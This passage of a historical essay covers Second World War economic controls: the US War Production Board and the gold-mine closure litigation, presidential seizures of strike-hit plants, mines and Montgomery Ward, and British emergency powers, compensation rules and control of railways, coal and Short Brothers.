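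At its first meeting, in January 1942, the War Production Board told car companies to stop making passenger cars once they had filled that month's quotas. Defence work in the industry grew by 46 per cent in two months, and by July it made up an estimated 95 per cent of the industry's activity. Losing the civilian market pushed the companies into war work, but they still had customers because the armed services wanted their factories for tanks, trucks and aircraft engines. By the end of 1942, about 60 orders restricted the production of nearly 1,000 consumer products.

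Lifting the bans caused another quarrel. In July 1944 Nelson proposed letting some manufacturers prepare for peacetime production, partly to prevent mass unemployment when war orders fell. Military officials feared that this would persuade the public that the war was almost over. The head of the manpower agency expected workers to stay in civilian jobs instead of moving to places where war factories needed them. The White House brokered a compromise that phased in the changes, but officials suspended them when German resistance stiffened that winter. After Japan's surrender the Board quickly revoked most of its restrictions. That autumn President Truman used the reorganisation power in the First War Powers Act to abolish the Board and move its remaining functions to a new agency. His order appears in the Truman Library's *Creating the Civilian Production Administration and Terminating the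 War Production Board*.

### The closure of the gold mines

Gold mines could not switch to war work. The Board's Order L-208 closed them in October 1942, though owners could still use their mills and machine shops for highly rated war orders. The mines had already been short of supplies for months. Since 1941, officials had given copper and other essential mines priority for machinery, and by March 1942 gold mines could use only what they had on hand.

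Officials came to see the gold mines as the only large reserve of skilled men for the copper mines. The Board could not order miners to change jobs, but it could forbid gold mines to use equipment. In Order L-208 it did so, giving the shortage of materials as its only reason. The owners later argued that this made the order arbitrary. They said that earlier priority orders had already saved the equipment, and that the Board had no power to issue an order for the purpose of moving miners.

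The Court of Claims, which heard suits for money against the federal government, dismissed the owners' first case in 1950. It let a better-documented case proceed in 1952, but by then many owners had missed the six-year deadline for suing. That July, Congress let them sue anyway. The Senate committee behind the bill repeated an earlier finding that L-208 was based on a statistical mistake and had moved hardly any miners to essential work. In 1956 the Court of Claims found that six companies deserved payment. It rejected the claims of three others because they had not shown that they could have kept running without the order.

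The Supreme Court reversed that judgment by seven votes to two, according to Ballotpedia's *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co. et al. (1958)*. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co. et al* (1958), Justice Harold Burton held that in 1952 Congress had only removed the time limit and had not promised payment. He also rejected the claim that L-208 was arbitrary. The earlier orders had stopped the mines from buying equipment, while L-208 also stopped them from using the equipment they owned. He wrote that the Board could consider the effect on labour because the miners remained free to choose their next jobs.

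Burton reasoned that the owners were not owed compensation because the government had neither occupied nor needed their mines, and temporarily losing the most profitable use of property was not enough on its own to count as a taking. He added that such losses were minor beside the lives and freedom that people lose in war without compensation. That comparison helps explain why judges are reluctant to award money, but it does not show why gold-mine owners should have borne more of the cost than other owners.

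Justice Felix Frankfurter, in dissent, thought the courts should have settled whether the 1952 act created a right to payment before turning to the Constitution. Justice John Marshall Harlan disagreed with the majority about whether closing the mines was a taking. He argued that the owners would have had a strong claim if officials had seized the mines, raised a flag over them and then closed them, and he saw no reason why skipping those formalities should excuse the government from paying. Burton answered that a ban on using scarce equipment would also have closed the mines, and nobody would have called that a taking.

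### What persuaded companies to cooperate

Most companies had more to gain from war work than from resisting it. Under many contracts, the government repaid a manufacturer's costs and added a fixed fee. If a company expected to spend $10 million on a new kind of gun and agreed to a fee of $500,000, but the job cost $12 million, the government repaid the $12 million and the fee stayed at $500,000. The First War Powers Act forbade fees set as a percentage of actual cost, which would have let companies earn more by overspending.

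Even with a fee, a company that built a war factory risked owning one that was useless in peacetime. From August 1940 the Defense Plant Corporation, part of a federal lending agency, paid for factories and machinery and leased them to manufacturers. The government kept ownership, and the lease often gave the company an option to buy the factory after the war. *The Economics of America's World War II Mobilization* describes the wartime expansion as financed largely by the government and carried out by private business. Public money paid for roughly two-thirds of the new wartime plant.

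In October 1940 Congress gave tax relief to companies that built their own defence plants. A company could deduct the cost of an approved plant from its taxable profits over five years, instead of over the plant's useful life as was normal. For a $10 million factory with a life of 20 years, the yearly deduction rose from $500,000 to $2 million. At a 90 per cent tax rate, the extra deduction saved up to $1.35 million a year. The company would have no deductions left after five years, but it could expect lower tax rates by then.

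Congress also had to persuade workers and soldiers that owners were not getting rich from the war. Its excess profits tax applied to profits above either a company's pre-war average or a set return on its capital. From 1942 the rate was 90 per cent, though Congress promised to return a tenth of the tax after the war. The Renegotiation Act of April 1942 let officials reopen contracts and recover profits they considered excessive, because nobody could price a new weapon accurately and costs usually fell as workers gained experience.

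Suppose a company agrees to sell 1,000 tanks for $50,000 each, expecting them to cost $46,000 each to build. It learns to build them for $38,000, so its profit is $12 million instead of $4 million. In renegotiation, officials might take back $6 million of that profit. If the 90 per cent tax would have applied to the full $6 million, the government would have collected $5.4 million anyway and later returned $540,000. Renegotiation therefore leaves the government only about $1.1 million better off. But renegotiation also gave officials a reason to demand lower prices on the next contract, and it let them tell the public that they were pursuing war profits.

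The Senate gave the public another check on war production in March 1941, when it set up a committee under Harry Truman, who had found waste in the building of army camps. The committee held hearings on shortages, poor workmanship and favouritism, and in 1943 it exposed inspectors who had approved faulty aircraft engines at a Curtiss-Wright plant in Ohio. It criticised both companies and officials but left the president to run the war. The government could withhold materials from companies that refused to cooperate, and in a few cases it seized their plants.

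### The charge of business capture

Critics said business had taken over the agencies that were supposed to control it. Many senior officials were "dollar-a-year men", executives who took a token salary from the government while their companies usually kept paying them. In 1918 McAdoo had made railroad managers give up their company posts, but Nelson and his predecessors did not ask that of their recruits, who could help decide which industries got scarce materials. Truman's committee attacked the practice in January 1942. Nelson replied that he couldn't otherwise recruit people who understood mass production, and the committee let him continue.

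Small manufacturers complained that the Board's system favoured big business, and the contracts gave critics more evidence. The 100 largest contractors received about two-thirds of the main war contracts by value between mid-1940 and September 1944. The carmakers' success in putting off serious cuts in 1941, when a former head of General Motors represented the government, also fits the complaint well.

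The Board's defenders reasonably answered criticism of the contracts by noting that few small firms had the engineers, tools and floor space to build a tank, and that the armed services, not the Board, chose the contractors. The Board also closed the civilian car market entirely, which an agency captured by business would have been unlikely to do. Executives probably affected the timing of controls and the distribution of work more than the overall direction of policy. By 1943 the Army and Navy were more likely than business to have captured the Board.

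### Did the controls cause the output?

American factories produced 296,429 aircraft, 88,410 tanks and nearly 2.7 million machine guns between July 1940 and July 1945, according to Wanek. The Board valued munitions output at $31.6 billion in 1942 and $56.4 billion in 1943, at constant prices. The journalist Eliot Janeway credited the Controlled Materials Plan with this increase, and many later historians agreed.

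Rockoff had once shared that view, but he and Landon-Lane use monthly figures to argue against it. Munitions output had reached 86 per cent of its wartime peak by the time the plan became compulsory in July 1943. Copper production had peaked in June, and aluminium production peaked in October. Contractors also did not seem desperate for allotments. In the third quarter of 1943, the agencies passed on only 93.2 per cent of the carbon steel the Board had given them. They may have kept some of the rest as a reserve, but they would probably have found a use for more of it if steel had been very scarce.

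Landon-Lane and Rockoff found that most types of munitions production sped up in January 1942 and slowed in late 1943 or 1944. They think output lagged at first mainly because factories took time to build and equip. They compare the rush for war contracts to the California gold rush of 1849. Their findings are strong evidence against Janeway's claim for the plan, though they do not settle how much the Board contributed. The services knew about the plan from November 1942 and were already cutting their programmes under pressure from the Board, which could have eased shortages before the plan formally began. The Board also stopped car production the same month munitions output began to climb faster. But the country had just entered the war, so we cannot tell from the timing how much of the change came from the ban and how much from the new orders.

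War industries produced a great deal, but not necessarily efficiently. The economist Simon Kuznets estimated that in early 1943 they were only about 75 per cent as efficient as comparable peacetime industries had been in 1939. The economic historian Alexander Field estimates that manufacturing productivity, meaning output for a given amount of labour and capital, fell during the war and was still lower in 1948 than in 1941. He argues that the government got more weapons by putting far more people and machines to work, and that sudden changes of product, shortages and hoarding made many of them less productive.

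Workers in some aircraft plants and shipyards did sharply cut the hours needed to build each plane or ship. Field accepts this but argues that much of what they learned was of little use for making peacetime goods. His estimates depend on how economists value weapons that had no ordinary market price, so the size of the fall in productivity is less certain than the difficulty of conversion. Wartime officials also cared less about productivity than about getting weapons on time.

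The historian Mark Wilson puts more weight on public investment, arguing in *Destructive Creation* (2016) that government-owned plants and experienced military procurement officers did much of what the public later credited to free enterprise. Business leaders had promoted the free-enterprise account in wartime publicity campaigns, while complaining about renegotiation and other controls. Wilson's evidence also limits the comparison with the gold rush. Prospectors in 1849 generally bought their own tools and risked finding nothing, whereas a wartime manufacturer could often lease a factory from the government and sell the government everything it made there.

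## American seizures of factories, mines and a retailer, 1941 to 1946

Between June 1941 and the end of 1946 the United States government seized several dozen factories, mines, railroads and other businesses, mostly because of labour disputes. It usually wanted to get strikers back to work or make an employer obey an official ruling, and seldom wanted to manage the business itself. It returned the business once it had succeeded.

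### The number of seizures

Justice Felix Frankfurter attached a table of presidential seizures since the Civil War to his opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's 1952 steel case. By his count, President Roosevelt made twelve seizures, eight of them over labour disputes, before June 1943, when Congress gave him a general power to take over strike-bound plants. He then made eight more labour seizures in less than ten months.

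| Business | Period of seizure | Cause | Change for workers during the seizure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Shipbuilding, New Jersey | August 1941 to January 1942 | A 17-day strike | Union members had to keep up their membership |
| General Cable, New Jersey | One week in August 1942 | A three-day strike | None |
| S. A. Woods Machine Company, Boston | August 1942 to August 1945 | The owner's refusal of a labour ruling, without a strike | Union members had to keep up their membership |
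| Western Electric, Baltimore | December 1943 to March 1944 | A strike against a ruling that rejected racial segregation | None |
| Los Angeles Department of Water and Power | Six days in February 1944 | A strike at a city-owned utility | None |
| Jenkins Bros., Connecticut | April to June 1944 | The owner's refusal of a labour ruling, without a strike | A wage increase |

Seizure usually got people back to work quickly. Workers were on strike in eleven of these first sixteen labour cases when the government took over. Six of the strikes ended that day and the other five within a week, although the coal miners soon walked out again. Some of the strikes might have ended anyway, and the table does not compare them with strikes that the government left alone.

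Sources can give different totals for the whole war without contradicting one another, because they count different things. One row of Frankfurter's table may cover a single factory in New Jersey or thousands of coal mines, and a business seized twice appears twice. John Blackman's *Presidential Seizure in Labor Disputes* leaves out plants seized for bad management but includes disputes from other wars. *Industrialists in Olive Drab* (Ohly 1999) covers the Army's takeovers, so it leaves out most of the businesses that the Navy and the civilian departments ran.

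### From inherent power to statute

In September 1940 Congress passed the Selective Training and Service Act. Section 9 let the president seize a plant that could make necessary military supplies if its owner refused to fill a government order or to put it ahead of other work. A 1916 law had a similar provision. Neither law covered an ordinary strike, in which the owner was willing to fill the order but had no one to do the work.

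Roosevelt seized three strike-hit defence companies in 1941 without citing a statute. His orders mentioned the companies' government contracts and the government-owned machinery, materials or unfinished ships on their premises. His attorney general, Robert Jackson, argued that the president had a constitutional duty to keep the defence effort going and to obtain the supplies for which Congress had voted money. In the summer of 1941 the Senate passed an amendment allowing plant seizures, but the House rejected it, according to a note to the dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952).

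The declaration of war in December 1941 strengthened Roosevelt's position. Frankfurter found that existing law supported three of the twelve early seizures. Six others came after Congress declared war. The remaining three, the labour seizures of 1941, had neither a statute nor a declared war to support them.

The War Labor Disputes Act of 25 June 1943, also called the Smith-Connally Act, gave the president the authority he had lacked to seize plants, mines and other facilities. He first had to find that a labour dispute had interrupted a facility's work, that the interruption would unduly impede the war effort and that seizure was necessary to keep the facility running. He had to return it within 60 days after its "productive efficiency" was restored. Workers kept their existing terms of employment unless the War Labor Board, the agency that settled wartime disputes, approved a change. Anyone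 who encouraged a strike at a seized plant risked a fine of up to $5,000 and a year in prison.

Roosevelt vetoed the act because it required unions to give 30 days' notice of a strike, after which the government would hold a secret ballot of the workers. He thought this would encourage strikes by giving workers an official occasion to vote for one. He also opposed the act's ban on political contributions by unions. The seizure power was not a reason for his veto. Both houses overrode the veto the same day. Many members were furious with the coal miners, who had stopped work three times that spring.

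Union leaders had fought an earlier version of the bill in 1941. James Carey, secretary of the Congress of Industrial Organizations (CIO), a federation of unions, told a Senate subcommittee that it would create a "Government-sponsored strike-breaking agency". Senator Harold Burton asked him whether seizure might amount to nationalising industry if it continued forever. Carey replied that even temporary seizure would destroy collective bargaining. Burton later joined the Supreme Court and wrote the opinion that denied compensation to the gold-mine owners.

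After the 1943 act, the government increasingly relied on the statute but kept in reserve the argument that it had inherent power to seize plants. In 1944 a federal judge in Kentucky upheld the Army's seizure of Ken-Rad, a maker of radio tubes, and held that it would have been proper even without a statute. The government's power to make new seizures under the act ended on 31 December 1946, when President Truman proclaimed the end of hostilities. Its power to operate plants it already held ended six months later, according to Frankfurter's notes on FindLaw.

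### The steps of a seizure

To see how a seizure worked, suppose that in 1944 workers at the pump company from the start of this history want a contract with a "maintenance of membership" clause. Nobody would have to join the union, but members would have to stay in it until the contract expired. The company refuses, and the dispute goes to the War Labor Board, whose members represent employers, unions and the public. After a hearing, the Board orders the company to accept the clause, but the company still refuses.

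The Board can't enforce its own order, so it refers the case to the president. He signs an executive order naming the company, stating the findings the 1943 act requires and directing a department to take possession. The Army ran most of the seized factories, the Navy took shipyards and some aircraft plants, and the Interior Department took the coal mines. In this case the Secretary of War chooses a colonel who knows the industry and gives him lawyers, accountants and a specialist in labour relations.

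The colonel goes to the factory, hands the manager a copy of the order and asks for his cooperation. Soldiers or clerks post notices at the gates announcing that the government has taken possession, and they may raise a flag. If the manager agrees, he continues to run the factory under the colonel's supervision. If he refuses, the colonel has to find someone else to run it. At S. A. Woods, the Army brought in another manufacturer, which ran the plant for three years.

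The accountants then count the cash, stock and unfinished work, because someone may later have to separate the company's earnings from the government's. Suppose the factory holds half-built pumps worth $200,000. The government spends $60,000 finishing them and sells them for $300,000. It must credit the company with the $200,000, which leaves a $40,000 profit from government operation. A cooperative company could avoid much of this bookkeeping by agreeing to use its own money and keep its usual accounts. If the company did not cooperate, the Army might have to pay wages and suppliers out of public funds and argue about every item afterwards.

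The colonel next puts the Board's ruling into effect, which is the purpose of the seizure and may take only a notice to employees and a change to the payroll. Leaving is harder, because the dispute will restart if the company plans to cancel the clause as soon as he goes. If the company promises to honour the ruling, the colonel closes the accounts, asks for a release from any claims and hands the factory back.

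The 60-day limit did little to settle such cases because the period began only when a factory had regained its productive efficiency, and officials could argue that one facing another strike had not yet done so. The government held the coal mines for nearly eight months under the act and most of its Montgomery Ward properties for almost ten.

### North American Aviation, June 1941

North American Aviation built bombers and training planes at Inglewood, near Los Angeles. On 5 June 1941 its workers struck for higher pay while the National Defense Mediation Board, the weaker forerunner of the War Labor Board, was still considering their case. The country was officially at peace, but Britain depended on American aircraft and the Army was trying to expand its own air force. National leaders of the strikers' union, the United Automobile Workers, condemned the strike and told the workers to return.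 They blamed Communists in the local union. Jackson did too, and he thought the dispute was closer to an insurrection than an ordinary strike.

On 9 June Roosevelt ordered the Secretary of War to take over the plant. About 2,500 soldiers, some with fixed bayonets, drove the pickets from the gates, and an Air Corps officer took formal charge. The strike ended the next day. The company's managers had wanted the plant open, so they kept running it.

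Soldiers cleared the road to the factory, but they could not have built the aircraft themselves. The workers returned partly because their national union opposed the strike, draft officials threatened to cancel the deferments of men who stayed out, and the Mediation Board was still willing to hear their claims. The government returned the plant on 2 July, after the company and the union accepted the Board's recommendations. Although the strike had been broken, these gave the strikers much of what they had wanted, including a wage increase and maintenance of membership.

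Many in the labour movement tolerated the use of troops because the strikers' own leaders had disowned them. Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union on 22 June also turned American Communists into supporters of war production, which removed one source of strikes. The case is therefore weak evidence that a president can send soldiers to a plant and expect cooperation. Jackson, who had once defended the seizure, also declined to treat it as a legal precedent when he was a U.S. Supreme Court justice in 1952.

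The other two labour seizures of 1941 put more pressure on employers. Federal Shipbuilding had refused the maintenance-of-membership clause that the Mediation Board recommended, and the Navy took over the yard with the clause in effect. Air Associates, a New Jersey maker of aircraft parts, had hired replacements for strikers. The Army arrived in October, after the workers had ended their second strike, and still put the strikers back in their jobs.

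### Brewster Aeronautical, April 1942

The Navy seized Brewster Aeronautical because the company was failing to deliver aircraft. Brewster had plants in New York, New Jersey and Pennsylvania and large orders for fighters and dive bombers. It had grown much faster than its managers could handle. At its main factory, a multi-storey building in Queens, workers had to take finished planes apart to get them to an airfield.

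On 18 April 1942 Roosevelt used his general powers to order the Navy to take possession of the company. The Navy appointed George Westervelt, a retired officer who had helped William Boeing design his first aeroplane, to run it. The old leadership left. About a month later the Navy returned the company to private control, with a new president from another aircraft manufacturer.

The Navy's seizure of Brewster was harsher on the owners than most of the labour seizures. The Navy held the company only briefly but used that time to change who ran it, whereas at North American the government had kept the managers and left the business much as it was. Brewster's shareholders still owned the company when the Navy returned it, but the Navy, its largest customer, had influenced the choice of its leaders.

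Output remained poor. Brewster went through further changes of management, and the shipbuilder Henry Kaiser took over in 1943 at the Navy's urging. Strikes and quarrels with the union continued. The company built 735 Corsair fighters, but other manufacturers built far more of them. The Navy cancelled Brewster's contract in May 1944, when it no longer needed the extra production, and some workers protested by refusing to leave the plant.

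Westervelt could replace executives in a month, but he could not give Brewster a suitable factory, experienced supervisors or a workforce that trusted the management. The Navy eventually solved its problem by buying aircraft elsewhere. Brewster's later record suggests that seizure works better when a single dispute has stopped a capable business than when the business itself doesn't work. It doesn't prove that the Navy made matters worse, because nobody knows how Brewster would have done without the seizure.

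### The coal mines, 1943 and 1946

In 1943 the United Mine Workers, led by John L. Lewis, demanded an extra $2 a day and pay for the time miners spent travelling underground to the coal face. To hold down inflation, the War Labor Board had limited most general wage increases to 15 per cent above January 1941 levels, and the miners had already received the increase this allowed. Lewis refused to argue his case before the Board. Miners began to walk out in late April, and by 1 May most of the industry had shut down.

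Roosevelt ordered Harold Ickes, the Secretary of the Interior, to seize the mines. Ickes left the companies' executives in place as federal managers. On the evening of 2 May, shortly before Roosevelt's radio address to the miners, Lewis announced that they would return to work. He said they would work for the government while he negotiated. The miners stopped work again in the first week of June and again later that month.

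Ickes had little leverage over the strikers. About half a million miners worked across many states, often in towns where almost everyone supported the union. Soldiers could guard a mine but not dig coal, and imprisoning Lewis might have prolonged the strike. Roosevelt threatened to ask Congress to raise the draft age to 65 for non-combat service so that he could conscript strikers. Congress responded with the War Labor Disputes Act, which made it a crime to encourage a strike in a seized mine. The Justice Department used the act against some local miners but did not prosecute Lewis.

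Ickes raised the miners' weekly pay within the wage rules by lengthening their hours to a six-day week of eight-hour days. The government returned the last mines on 12 October, and miners in some districts began to walk out the same day. By 1 November the strike was general again, and Roosevelt seized the mines a second time, now under the new act.

Two days later Ickes and Lewis agreed to raise a typical miner's daily earnings by about $1.50. Officially, most of the increase paid for underground travel and a shorter lunch break, so the Board could approve it without openly abandoning its limit on wages. Miners had to work longer for some of the money, but Lewis had obtained much more than the Board had first been willing to allow. The owners had little part in the agreement, though they would have to follow it after the government returned the mines in June 1944.

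The 1943 seizures got coal moving, and the country avoided a long shutdown in the middle of the war. But a government that seizes a business to defeat a strike becomes the employer the strikers bargain with. Lewis was now bargaining with a government that needed coal more urgently than the mine owners did and could change wage policy to get it.

The government was tougher after the war. Truman seized the soft-coal mines in May 1946, and his Interior Secretary signed a contract with Lewis that created a welfare fund for miners. When Lewis gave notice in November that the contract was over, a federal judge ordered him to withdraw the notice. The miners walked out, and the judge fined the union $3.5 million and Lewis $10,000. Federal law normally prevented judges from issuing such orders in labour disputes, but in 1947 the Supreme Court held that this rule did not apply when the government was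 operating the mines. It cut the union's fine to $700,000 on condition that the union obeyed. By then Lewis had sent the miners back to work.

The 1943 and 1946 mine seizures differed partly in the government's willingness to use the courts. The mines had the same kinds of owners and the miners had the same leader both times, but in 1946 the government asked for a court order against the whole union, and a judge enforced it with a very large fine.

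### Montgomery Ward, 1944 and 1945

Montgomery Ward sold clothes, tools and household goods through its shops and mail-order catalogues. Sewell Avery, its chairman, detested the New Deal and thought the War Labor Board had no authority over a civilian retailer. In 1942 he accepted a maintenance-of-membership clause only after Roosevelt directly ordered him to. When the union contract expired in December 1943, Avery said the union no longer represented most of the Chicago employees and refused the Board's order to extend the contract. The employees went on strike in April 1944.

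Roosevelt ordered a takeover. On 26 April, a platoon of 30 soldiers with rifles entered the company's Chicago headquarters, according to *April 8, 1952*, an ABA Journal article on the later steel seizure. Attorney General Francis Biddle flew in to deal with Avery personally. The next day Avery refused to leave his office or cooperate, and Biddle had two soldiers carry him out. Newspapers across the country printed a photograph of the elderly Avery sitting in the soldiers' arms with his hands folded.

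The Commerce Department ran the Chicago properties for less than two weeks. A federal labour agency held an election, the union won, and the government left on 9 May. A House committee investigated the seizure and split along party lines.

Avery still refused to follow the Board's orders, and another strike began in Detroit that December. Roosevelt ordered the Army to take over Ward's properties in seven cities. This time the soldiers did not remove Avery from headquarters, and he continued to resist. Because the company would not cooperate, Army officers had to run its shops and warehouses with public money and whatever help they could get from its staff.

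The government asked a federal court in Chicago to confirm its authority to seize Ward's properties. The 1943 act covered a plant, mine or facility equipped for the "manufacture, production, or mining" of articles that might be useful in the war. Ward argued that it sold goods but did not produce them. In January 1945 Judge Philip Sullivan agreed. He also held that the Constitution did not give the president power to seize the properties without a statute, but he let the Army stay during the appeal.

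The appeal court reversed his decision in June by two votes to one. The majority read "production" broadly, to include getting goods to the people who used them. Biddle had claimed an inherent power in testimony to Congress, but according to FindLaw, his formal opinion to Roosevelt and the appeal court's ruling both relied on the 1943 act. The Army returned the properties in October 1945, and the Supreme Court then ordered the case dismissed because the dispute was no longer live.

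Sullivan's reading fits the words of the act better. If moving and selling goods counts as producing them, almost any business is open to seizure, and Congress had no need to list manufacturing, production and mining. The majority had a practical reason for its view, since a strike that Avery provoked and won might have led other employers and unions to defy the Board. That explains why officials wanted the power, but it doesn't show that Congress had granted it.

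The government had more trouble winning acceptance for the seizure of Ward than for that of North American, partly because the link to the war was harder to see. Many people saw the photograph as soldiers removing a shopkeeper over a union contract, although Biddle could argue that Ward supplied farmers and that the Board's authority was at stake. Avery remained chairman until 1955.

### Payment for losses

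The 1940 and 1943 acts both promised owners "fair and just" compensation but did not explain how to calculate it. Several other seizure laws were more helpful to owners. The Lever Act of 1917, for example, let an owner who disliked the government's offer collect 75 per cent of it immediately and sue for the rest. The owner of a seized coal mine had no guarantee of early payment.

*United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), the case of the small mining company introduced earlier, settled part of the question. When the owner asked for payment, the government argued that its possession of the mines had been largely symbolic because the companies' own managers had continued to run them. All five justices in the majority rejected this argument because the government had publicly taken control and made the managers its agents. Justice William Douglas later took the case to mean that the government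 owes compensation even for a seizure that lasts only a week or a month.

The Court did not settle how much the government must pay when a seizure helps the owner. Suppose a mine would have lost $30,000 during a long strike. The government seizes and reopens it, and it loses only $10,000, including $2,000 from a wage increase that officials ordered. The owner is $20,000 better off before any compensation. Under Justice Hugo Black's rule the government would owe him $10,000, and under Justice Stanley Reed's it would owe $2,000.

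Black's rule is easier to apply because nobody has to estimate how long a hypothetical strike would have lasted. Reed's rule avoids giving owners a windfall, but it requires them to prove which losses the government caused. Pewee took until 1951, eight years after the seizure, to do this.

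## British wartime control and the purchase of firms

American officials who seized factories in the Second World War left legal title with the owners and later returned the factories to them. British ministers could also buy all of a company's shares without the shareholders' consent, but they did this to only a few companies. The railways and nearly all the coal mines stayed in private ownership throughout the war, and the government elected in 1945 nationalised them by ordinary Acts of Parliament.

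### The Emergency Powers Acts

Parliament passed the first Emergency Powers (Defence) Act on 24 August 1939, eight days before Germany invaded Poland. The government wanted both Houses to finish the bill that day, according to Hansard (1939), the official record of Parliament's debates.

The UK's *Emergency Powers (Defence) Act 1939* let the King (in practice, ministers) make whatever Defence Regulations seemed "necessary or expedient" for defence, public order, the war or essential supplies. The regulations could authorise officials to take possession or control of any business, acquire any property except land, search premises and detain people. They could also suspend or amend other Acts of Parliament, but they could not conscript people for the armed forces or industry, or have civilians tried by court martial. A minister told the House of Lords, in Hansard (1939), that the government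 could have obtained the same powers under the equivalent Act of 1914, and that the new Act simply spelled them out.

German tanks had reached the Channel by 22 May 1940, twelve days after Winston Churchill became prime minister. That afternoon Clement Attlee, the Labour leader and a member of Churchill's coalition government, asked the Commons to pass a second bill in a single day (Hansard, 1940). Both Houses passed it, and it became law that evening. An Australian minister who proposed a similar law a month later said the two Houses had needed less than three hours (Historic Hansard, 1940).

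The 1940 Act allowed regulations requiring people to place "themselves, their services, and their property" at the King's disposal. Attlee explained in Hansard (1940) that the Minister of Labour would be able to order anyone to do any job at the normal pay for that job. Viscount Caldecote told the Lords that taking control of a factory was no use without managers, so the government would be able to compel an unwilling management to keep running it (Hansard, 1940). American officials could not compel managers in this way at the plants they seized.

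UK Parliament's *Emergency Powers (Defence) Act 1940* reports that some historians see the 1940 Act as mainly a symbolic gesture to intimidate the enemy. James Maxton, a socialist MP, said during the debate that the government could already do everything Attlee had described. He was largely right about property, but the 1939 Act had expressly ruled out industrial conscription, so the power over labour was new.

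Parliament kept some control over how ministers used their wartime powers. Ministers had to lay each regulation before both Houses, and either House could pass a motion asking the King to annul it. In 1939 MPs attacked the first regulations as wider than the emergency could justify, as Hansard shows, and ministers rewrote several, including the one on detention. In April 1941 the King agreed to annul an order that would have let theatres open on Sundays, according to Hansard (1941). Regulations on war production were harder to defeat because the coalition parties held nearly every seat. The Acts also lapsed unless Parliament asked for another year, and Hansard (1944) shows that it was still doing so in July 1944.

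### Workers, owners and consent

The 1940 bill passed without a vote, but several MPs on the left wanted to know whether owners would give up as much as workers. David Kirkwood, a Labour MP and engineer, repeatedly asked whether the government would conscript wealth as well as labour. Attlee answered that it was taking power over "all persons and all property". William Gallacher, the only Communist in the Commons, predicted that private property would survive the war intact.

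In return, Attlee promised workers that the government would tax the excess profits of controlled factories at 100 per cent. Unions had agreed to let unskilled workers do skilled jobs, and an employer who refused to restore the old rules after the war would lose the right to government contracts. Kirkwood remembered similar promises from the First World War, and said that by 1920 skilled engineers were earning less than London street sweepers.

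Workers had more reason to believe the promises this time because Labour ministers were making them. Churchill had made Ernest Bevin, the head of the country's largest trade union, Minister of Labour. Bevin gave few direct orders at first and preferred to negotiate with unions and employers. From March 1941 he barred workers in listed factories from leaving their jobs without permission, but he also guaranteed those workers a weekly wage and barred employers from dismissing them at will.

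Even so, Bevin could not stop every strike by making it illegal. In January 1942 officials prosecuted about a thousand striking miners from Betteshanger colliery in Kent, and magistrates jailed three of their leaders and fined other strikers. The men stayed out until they had won most of what they wanted. The government then released the three leaders, and very few of the strikers paid their fines.

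### Payment after the hotel case

After the De Keyser's hotel case of 1920, the Crown had to pay for property it occupied in wartime, but Parliament could still decide how much. Later that year, Parliament passed an Indemnity Act that replaced most remaining claims from the First World War with payments on terms it set.

Parliament set the terms of compensation at the start of the Second World War. On 1 September 1939, the government introduced a bill to compensate people for action taken under its emergency powers (Hansard, 1939). It became the Compensation (Defence) Act 1939. The owner of a building occupied by the government received the rent a tenant would have paid just before the occupation, plus the cost of repairing damage beyond ordinary wear. Compensation for goods started from the price the owner could have expected in an ordinary sale. A tribunal settled disputes.

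Suppose the army takes over a hotel that would have let for £4,000 a year, stays for three years and does £2,000 of damage. Wartime demand pushes the rent of similar hotels up to £5,000, and the owner loses £10,000 in profits. Under the Act, he receives £12,000 in rent and £2,000 for the damage, but nothing for the rise in rents or the lost profits. The Act gave owners a clear right to payment while protecting the Treasury from paying prices that the war had raised.

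### Railways and coal mines under private ownership

| Business | Owner during the war | Who ran it | Who took the profit or loss | After the war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main railways | The companies | The companies' managers, for the Minister of Transport | The Treasury, after a fixed payment to the companies | Nationalised in 1948 |
| Coal mines, from June 1942 | The companies | The companies' managers, under regional controllers | Mainly the companies, which shared some costs | Nationalised in 1947 |
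| Short Brothers, from March 1943 | The government | Directors whom the minister chose | The government | Stayed in government hands |
| Power Jets, from spring 1944 | The government | Directors whom the minister chose | The government | Became a government research establishment in 1946 |

The Minister of Transport took control of the main railways at the beginning of September 1939. He gave his orders through a committee of the companies' own senior managers, who could keep their company posts, unlike William McAdoo's managers in 1918. From 1941 the government paid the companies and London's public transport board a fixed sum of about £43 million a year, a figure an MP later cited in Hansard (1946). The Treasury kept any net earnings above that sum and would have had to cover any shortfall.

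The Treasury made a large profit because wartime trains were full and the government had raised fares and freight charges in 1940. The American government had paid railroads a similar fixed rent in 1918 but lost heavily, partly because it raised its rates too late.

The arrangement for coal, known as dual control, was more awkward. In June 1942 a new Ministry of Fuel and Power took charge of how the mines worked, and its regional controllers could give orders to pit managers. But the mine owners still employed and paid those managers, and stood to gain or lose from what they did. A controller might want a manager to work the richest seam at once, while the owner might prefer to save it for peacetime.

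Coal output fell from about 231 million tons in 1939 to about 183 million in 1945. Much of the fall came before 1942, so dual control was not the main reason. Many young miners had left for the army or better-paid factories, and those who stayed were older and had worn-out machinery. From December 1943 Bevin used a ballot to send some young conscripts to the mines instead of the forces. In early 1944 large strikes took place in South Wales and Yorkshire.

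### Short Brothers, 1943

Short Brothers, which built the Sunderland flying boat and the Stirling bomber at Rochester in Kent, could not build enough aircraft, though the Air Ministry had no complaint about its designs. Lord Brabazon, a former Minister of Aircraft Production and one of the firm's first customers, said in a debate recorded in Hansard that Shorts had done well when it made two or three aircraft a year and one man knew everything that was going on. Since then, he said, the aircraft industry had grown sixtyfold, most of its workers were new, and the ministry kept changing its requirements. Lord Geddes said that Shorts had at one time needed about 120,000 hours of work to build an aircraft when another firm needed 40,000 for a comparable one.

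The government tried milder measures first. According to Hansard (1943), Sir Stafford Cripps, the Minister of Aircraft Production, told MPs that he had based his decision to act on an inquiry by Sir George Schuster, an MP, and Robert Barlow, a government adviser on industry. Schuster and Barlow found the senior management of Short Brothers at fault. Oswald Short, the last of the founding brothers, resigned as chairman in January 1943, according to Grace's Guide's *Short Brothers and Harland*. The directors turned down the ministry's candidate to succeed him and chose Sir Frederick Heaton, then overruled Heaton's plans for reform. Cripps appointed a controller, who reported that he could not do the job without complete government control of the company.

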